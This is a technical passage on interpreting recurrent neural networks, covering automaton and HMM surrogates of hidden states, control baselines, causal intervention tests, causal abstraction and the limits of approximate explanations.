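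A network can have discrete states even if a plot of its hidden vectors shows no clusters. The hidden vectors of the network for language 5 looked like scattered points, yet the method found a stable automaton with seven states.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested the usual clustering method on the same languages. For each language, they trained ten networks from different initial hidden vectors and extracted an automaton from each network at every cluster count from 3 to 15, giving 130 automata per language. The share of automata that made no errors on the test strings averaged 75%, ranging from 50% for language 3 to 100% for language 1. Many failures were unavoidable, because three clusters cannot represent an automaton that needs five or six states. With enough clusters, the results varied little between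 networks.

Wang and colleagues present this as an answer to Kolen's worry about sensitivity to initial conditions. But they varied the hidden vector from which each network started its training, while Kolen's argument concerns small differences that grow inside one trained network. The success of the extraction is more relevant evidence, because extraction would rarely have worked if the trained networks had been chaotic.

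Their results for language 5 are also hard to explain by architectural bias. This language contains the strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, so recent symbols are not enough to classify a string. After 750 passes through the training data, the network classified 44% of test strings correctly and the extracted automaton 67%. After 800 passes, both classified all of them correctly, so the correct states appeared only when the network had learned the task.

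None of this evidence covers a network trained on novels or source code, where no finite automaton is known to be correct. But the theory suggests a simple test of whether such a network has discrete memory. The analyst runs the network twice on the same passage, starting from different hidden vectors, and plots the distance between the two runs' hidden vectors as they read. The analyst does this once with nearly identical starting vectors and once with vectors from two very different histories.

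| Behaviour of the network | Tiny difference | Large difference |
|---|---|---|
| chaotic | grows | stays large |
| remembers only recent inputs | disappears | disappears |
| discrete memory | disappears | can persist |
| continuous memory, such as a running total | persists | persists |

A network can combine several of these behaviours, so the analyst should repeat the test on many passages.

### Controls for a fitted surrogate

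Each control repeats the analysis with one thing changed.

| What changes | Sign that the states are artefacts | Sign that they belong to the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| untrained network in place of the source network | similar states, nearly the same fidelity | much lower fidelity without training |
| Markov model in place of the surrogate | recent symbols predict the output just as well | the surrogate separates histories with the same recent symbols |
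| random seed | equally good fits give different states | the same states return |
| number of states | borders move everywhere | states stay or divide cleanly |
| method of partition | only one method finds the states | different methods find them |

**The untrained network** should have the same architecture as the trained network and the same kind of random starting weights. The analyst runs it on the same text, fits the same kind of surrogate, and gives each state the trained network's average output over the positions assigned to that state. This shows how well the untrained network's states can account for the trained network's behaviour. Suppose a one-state surrogate diverges from the trained network by 1.2 nats, a surrogate based on the untrained network by 0.7, and the real surrogate by 0.5. The real surrogate's states then reduce the divergence by 0.7 nats, but the untrained network's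 states already reduce it by 0.5. Several untrained networks are better than one, since some random weights will happen to work well.

**The Markov model** tests whether the states only summarize recent symbols. In *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén recommend finite-memory models extracted from untrained networks as baselines for trained ones. An ordinary fixed-order model serves the same purpose and is easier to explain, but the comparison is fair only if both models have the same number of groups. With 65 characters, there are 4,225 possible pairs of recent characters, so the analyst has to merge pairs with similar predictions until 20 groups remain. Comparing passages that end in the same ten characters but differ earlier, for example in whether a quotation is open, also helps. If the surrogate state differs reliably between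 them, it must record something older than those ten characters.

**New random seeds** can be used to refit the surrogate or retrain the source network. Refitting the surrogate to the same hidden vectors tests whether those vectors determine the states. If equally good fits disagree, the cause may be a split state, a lack of data or a local optimum. Retraining the source network tests whether the states depend on that particular network. If they do, they may still be real, because two networks can solve the same task differently. To compare networks, the analyst should match states by the characters they cover, since the coordinates of different networks have no common meaning. Agreement between trained networks is weak evidence of learning, because untrained networks all group histories by recent symbols and so tend to agree too.

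**Refitting with other numbers of states** shows whether the borders are stable. Suppose the analyst fits one model with 20 states and another with 25. For each of the 25 states, the analyst finds the largest share of its steps that falls in any one of the 20. Shares near 1 mean that the larger model has mostly subdivided the states of the smaller one. In the number-doubling example, the borders are arbitrary whether there are three regions or four, so the new region from 0.25 to 0.5 lies one third in the old region A and two thirds in B. A network with unstable borders may still have learned something, since belief vectors can vary continuously.

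**Other partitions** include k-means, a Gaussian HMM and methods that split groups by what the network does next. K-means clusters can change if the analyst rescales the coordinates, even though the vectors still contain the same information. As a baseline, the analyst can pick 20 recorded hidden vectors at random and assign every other vector to the nearest one. If this partition matches the network almost as closely as the fitted surrogate does, many other divisions of the hidden space would work equally well, and there is little reason to interpret the borders of the fitted one.

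The analyst should report the results for each state separately, because a single HMM can contain both states that the analysis created and states that the network learned. For example, a state for spaces may appear in every untrained network, while a state for open quotations appears only after training and reappears with new seeds and other methods. The quotation state is then the better candidate for an intervention.

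## Testing whether the network uses the states

A state that appears only after training, and reappears with new seeds and other methods, may still play no part in the network's predictions. The surrogate may depend on something that is only correlated with what the network uses. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) considers a model that uses only age and criminal record to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in American data, so a second model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions and still be wrong about how the first model makes them. Rudin argues that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use, depends on race.

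If two possible causes always occur together, an intervention can distinguish them where recordings can't. For example, when Torre and colleagues silenced the kick neurons, the switching stopped.

### Three interventions

In each test, the analyst runs the source network on held-out text up to some step, changes the hidden vector, and lets the network continue reading. The analyst makes the same change to the memory vector in an LSTM, and to every layer in a network with several layers, because the old information would otherwise survive there. The scores use the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$ between next-character predictions, averaged over many steps.

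**Replace the vector with its state's average.** Find the surrogate state at the chosen step, put the mean of that state in place of the hidden vector, and measure how far the prediction moves from the original. Call the average change $D_{\text{state}}$. Then repeat the test with the mean of all recorded vectors to get $D_{\text{all}}$. The score is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{state}}}{D_{\text{all}}}$$

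The score is 1 if replacing a hidden vector with its state's average leaves the network's prediction unchanged, and 0 if the state's average does no better than the overall average. The analyst should also calculate the score for characters 10 and 50 steps later, because the state's average may preserve the information the output layer uses now but lose information the network uses later.

One test **swaps hidden vectors between two contexts**. It takes two passages with the same surrogate state and the same latest character, replaces the first passage's hidden vector with the second's, and continues reading the first passage. The resulting change in the predictions is $D_{\text{same}}$. Repeating this for pairs that share their latest character but are in different states gives $D_{\text{different}}$. The score is $1 - D_{\text{same}}/D_{\text{different}}$. If the latest characters did not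 match, states that record only that character would score well. Causal scrubbing also uses exchanges that should leave behaviour unchanged. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) lists it among the established intervention methods.

Swapping an RNN's whole memory has the same effect as running the network on a new text that joins the beginning of the second passage to the rest of the first. The swapped vector is therefore always one the network can produce. But the test shows only whether the network treats the two histories alike, not which part of the hidden vector matters.

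**Push the vector into another state.** To move the network from state $i$ to state $j$, add $\mu_j - \mu_i$ to the hidden vector, which leaves its other details in place. Then start the surrogate in state $j$, run it on the same text, and compare its forecast with the network's predictions. With $q$ for the forecast, $p$ for the unchanged network and $p'$ for the pushed one, the score is

$$1 - \frac{D(q \,\|\, p')}{D(q \,\|\, p)}$$

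The score is 1 if the pushed network matches the forecast, 0 if the push leaves it just as far from the forecast as before, and negative if the push moves it further away. Pushes of the same length in random directions provide a baseline. The analyst can also check whether, after the original push, the network visits the states that the surrogate's transition probabilities predict.

Suppose a surrogate has one state for text outside quotations and another for text inside them, and it stays in the second state until a closing quotation mark appears. The analyst changes the network's hidden state from "outside" to "inside" and measures the probability of a closing mark at the end of the sentence.

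| Sentence ends | Forecast | Unchanged network | Pushed network | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right after the push | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| 30 characters later | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

In the first row, $D(q \,\|\, p')$ is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) = 0.023, and $D(q \,\|\, p)$ is 1.175, so the score is 1 − 0.023/1.175 = 0.98. The push clearly affects the output, but thirty characters later the network has almost returned to its original prediction. It probably stores the open quotation somewhere the push did not reach, so the surrogate's lasting "inside" state does not describe the direction the analyst changed.

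### Vectors the network never produces

Replacing and pushing can both create hidden vectors unlike those that occur naturally. For example, if a state covers a ring of hidden vectors, the average of those vectors lies in the empty middle. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that all three common intervention methods they examined produced unnatural vectors, and they built a small network to show the danger of such vectors.

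Their network has three ReLU units and chooses class A if any of them is active. The vectors that occur naturally are:

| Vector | Class | Active unit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | A | first |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | A | second |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | B | none |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | B | none |

The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to either class B vector changes the network's answer to A, as expected. But for (0, 0, 1, 0), the answer changes only because the addition activates the third unit, which is inactive for every natural vector.

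The replacement test fails in a different way on the same network. The average of the two class A vectors is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates none of the units, so the network assigns it to class B. An analyst who relied on this average would wrongly conclude that the class A vectors do not belong together. Moving the average back into the region that the natural vectors enclose, as Grant and colleagues suggest for changed vectors, would not help because it is already inside that region. Replacing each vector with the recorded vector nearest to its state's average is safer.

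Grant and colleagues also extended the network so that the same intervention produced class A in one context and an unexpected third class in another. Researchers therefore need to test an intervention in many contexts. An unnatural vector can still be harmless, though, because later weights may completely remove its unusual part.

*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score AI answers, automatically flags unusual vectors. It measures each changed vector's distance from the average in standard deviations, allowing for correlations, and flags distances above 2. This threshold would flag nearly every natural vector if the vectors were Gaussian with 100 dimensions, because their typical distance is about 10. If the natural vectors formed a ring, it would also miss a changed vector set to their average, which lies in the empty middle at distance zero. A better check compares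 the changed vector's distance to its nearest recorded neighbour with the nearest-neighbour distances of natural vectors from other text.

### Causal abstraction

These tests are based on the theory of causal abstraction. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a translation from the network's internal vectors to the model's variables such that changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the simple model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to degrees of faithfulness, which matters for a surrogate that is only approximately right.

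The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output. In each swap, the analyst replaces part of the network's internal vector with its value from another input and makes the matching replacement in the simple model. *PLOT* (2026) points out that a high score supports the match on the tested pairs but does not prove that the abstraction is exact. For an HMM, a divergence between the two output distributions can replace the count of agreements.

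*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) applies such swaps to GRUs that read a sequence of symbols and then repeat it. The researchers trained a rotation of the final hidden vector to look for a separate part for each position in the sequence. They then replaced one part with its value from another sequence and let the unchanged GRU produce its output. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), small networks turned out to store the sequence in a non-linear "onion" form. Adding a fixed difference between averages would probably fail on such a network even though the network uses the information, so that failure is weaker evidence of non-use than a failed swap of the whole vector.

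Allowing non-linear translations creates a bigger problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves the task, given the right translation. If every input has its own hidden vector, a flexible enough translation can identify the input and choose a new vector that produces whatever output the algorithm requires. The analyst would then be attributing to the network a computation that the translation performs.

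This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on a task that requires choosing which of two names correctly finishes a sentence. Flexible translations reached 100% accuracy on swaps even for untrained models with random weights. As the largest model trained, simpler translations also became sufficient, so the complexity a translation needs gives some information. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a translation learned from limited data will work on new inputs.

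A similar effect occurs in networks trained to respond as many times as an item has appeared. In one version of the task, the results of swaps in GRUs and LSTMs fit a program that counts up and then down better than one that keeps two separate counts. In another version, a flexible translation matched a GRU to the two-count program with over 95% accuracy. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) attributes this to the translation's flexibility, which allows it to match the same network to quite different programs.

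Fitting a Gaussian HMM fixes the translation from vectors to states before any intervention, which partly protects against a misleadingly high intervention score. An analyst who instead trains the translation to improve that score should repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network and report both scores.

### More than one explanation can pass

More than one explanation may get a perfect intervention score. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

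One search for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own found 85. Each part had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates, or about 45,500 in total. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 places in the network that matched one of them under every swap, with at least one match for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, possibly because it left the network less spare capacity. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match by the second.

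Méloux and colleagues note that uniqueness may not matter for predicting or controlling a network. It matters more for understanding how the network works. Much of the ambiguity about surrogate states concerns where the network stores them. If a network behaves exactly like a finite automaton, the smallest such automaton is unique apart from the names of its states, so analysts could agree on the states while disagreeing about which units hold them. Uniqueness is not guaranteed for an HMM that only approximates the network.

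### Machines inside game-playing networks

Applying the replacement test at every step turns the network into a machine with discrete states. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, did something close to this with GRUs that choose actions in games. They trained a small network to compress each hidden vector into units limited to −1, 0 or 1 and then rebuild the vector from them. They inserted this network into the GRU's recurrent connection and used a similar one for the observations where needed.

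Each distinct code became a state of an automaton that has one action per state. If the bottleneck reduced performance, the combined network was trained further to match the original network's action probabilities. Finally, a standard algorithm merged states that could be combined without contradicting the recorded transitions.

The first tests used tasks with known answers. In three artificial environments, the network had to identify which of four modes the environment was in, using the latest observation, a count of steps, or both. The method recovered the smallest correct machine in 11 of 12 trials. With a 16-unit bottleneck, it also did so for six of the seven Tomita grammars. The exception was the sixth grammar, for which it found 11 states instead of three.

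The table gives the ranges for six Atari games across four bottleneck sizes.

| Game | Original score | With bottleneck | After more training | States | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | – | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
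| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

The "With bottleneck" column is the most relevant for explaining the source network, because further training changes the network. Scores fell little or not at all in four games, but Breakout kept at most 11% of its score. Even after more training, the new network got stuck in Breakout after clearing the first screen, because it never pressed the fire button needed to continue. This situation is rare, so an average error over all steps would hardly have shown the failure.

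Koul and colleagues found that in Pong, the current observation alone determined the merged machine's next state, so the machine did not need memory. In Bowling and Freeway, the merged machines followed a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what was on the screen.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, later found that merging states had hidden much of what such machines do. In Pong, one merged state covered situations that looked quite different to a person. They therefore kept the unmerged machine and simplified only its diagram, for instance by drawing a long sequence without branches as one arrow. The simplified diagram kept the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation.

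The Pong machine had one main decision point, which it reached once per round. The branch it took there depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. To test whether such branches mattered, Danesh and colleagues removed them one at a time, forced the machine to take the most common remaining branch, and checked its score. The table shows some results for the larger of two bottleneck sizes.

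| Task | Decision points | After pruning | Score | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,080 |
| Space Invaders | 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| CartPole | 7 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 249 | 230 | 205 | 197 |

The machines for all seven Atari games studied ended with no decision points and no loss of score. The two studies thus describe Pong in nearly opposite ways. One machine responds to the screen without memory, and the other follows a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what is on the screen, yet both get the maximum score.

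Danesh and colleagues' games were deterministic, so a fixed sequence of actions could always work. Pruning showed that the observations were unnecessary for the score, but it also changed the machine's behaviour, because the unpruned machine did react to them. In CartPole, which starts from random positions, the decisions left after pruning made sense. The machine pushed left until the pole's velocity passed a threshold, then pushed right. The method was less successful on randomised Atari games, where different runs mostly visited different states and the machines were too large to read.

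### Is an approximate explanation worth having?

Rudin's objection to surrogates doesn't depend on any particular test. Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong," because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would equal it, and nobody would need the original. If a surrogate agrees with a model 90% of the time, a user can't trust its explanation of a particular case without knowing whether that case belongs to the other 10%. Rudin recommends using interpretable models from the start for high-stakes decisions, and calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

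The first part of this argument is too strong, because a surrogate can sometimes be both exact and much simpler, like the two-state automaton that describes the behaviour of van Rossem and Saxe's parity network. Rudin's practical advice still holds in that case, since one could use the automaton instead of the network. For text, however, the interpretable alternative can be much worse, as Krakovna's comparison of HMMs with LSTMs showed.

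Defenders of surrogates accept that these models are imperfect. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares them with scientific models, which help people understand the world despite leaving things out. Interpretable predictors also simplify the world, so imperfection alone isn't a reason to reject surrogates. But this defence applies only if someone has tested the surrogate and stated its limits. *Learning from learning machines* (2021) similarly calls for surrogates validated scientifically or with counterfactual tests.

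*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes these conditions precise. The analyst must specify which causal questions the surrogate will be used to answer, how often each question arises, and how to measure the error in each answer. The surrogate's overall error is its average error over those questions, weighted by frequency. For an HMM, one question might be "What happens to the next character if the network moves from state 3 to state 7?"

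An average still leaves Rudin's problem of the unknown 10%, so the analyst also has to find out where the errors occur. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Bucketing the Good Apples* by dividing the inputs into a region where swaps give the predicted results and one where they often don't, then looking for what distinguishes the two. For example, an HMM might pass the swap test in ordinary prose but fail inside nested quotations. A researcher studying ordinary prose could still use it, but a judge deciding one person's case would need to know that the explanation was right for that person.

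### When the data change

A simplified model can also make errors on kinds of input the analyst has not tested. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings with 20 kinds of brackets, nested up to 10 levels deep. They simplified the vectors that control which earlier symbols the network attends to, either by replacing each vector with the centre of its k-means cluster or by keeping only its components along a few main directions.

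The simplified network, with four dimensions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, it often gave different answers from the original, which remained almost perfect. The simplified network's vectors distinguished odd from even nesting depths but had lost finer differences in depth that the original needed.

A simplified model can also be more accurate than the network it approximates. When Friedman and colleagues simplified a network by making it attend to only one earlier symbol at a time, the simplified version's predictions stayed close to the original's except on deeper nesting, where the simplified version was slightly more accurate. Someone using it to predict the original's failures there would have predicted too few.

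A similar problem appeared in larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for closing brackets and repeated names, and smaller for spaces and common keywords. Simplifying one component that apparently copies earlier names reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java caused no clear gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the right bracket.

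One cause may be that important information sometimes accounts for little of the variance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping two principal components preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance with fewer than four. Neither study used recurrent networks, but the earlier example with two coordinates shows that a Gaussian HMM can lose information in the same way.

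An analyst can test an HMM surrogate for this problem in four steps:

1. Fit the surrogate on one kind of text and fix all its parameters.
2. Collect text that changes one thing at a time, such as longer quotations, deeper brackets or another programming language.
3. Measure the divergence from the source network and repeat the three interventions on each kind of text, comparing the surrogate with the network's actual predictions, even where they are wrong.
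4. If the scores fall, refit the surrogate on half of the new text with the same number of states and score it on the other half.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a 20-state surrogate captures 80% of the network's context-dependent behaviour on Java but only 45% on Python. If refitting on Python raises this to 78%, 20 states are enough for Python, but the original states were specific to Java. If refitting raises it only to 50%, then probably either the network makes distinctions in Python that 20 states can't represent, or the Gaussian fit produces the wrong states. With either result, the analyst should limit the original surrogate's explanation to Java.
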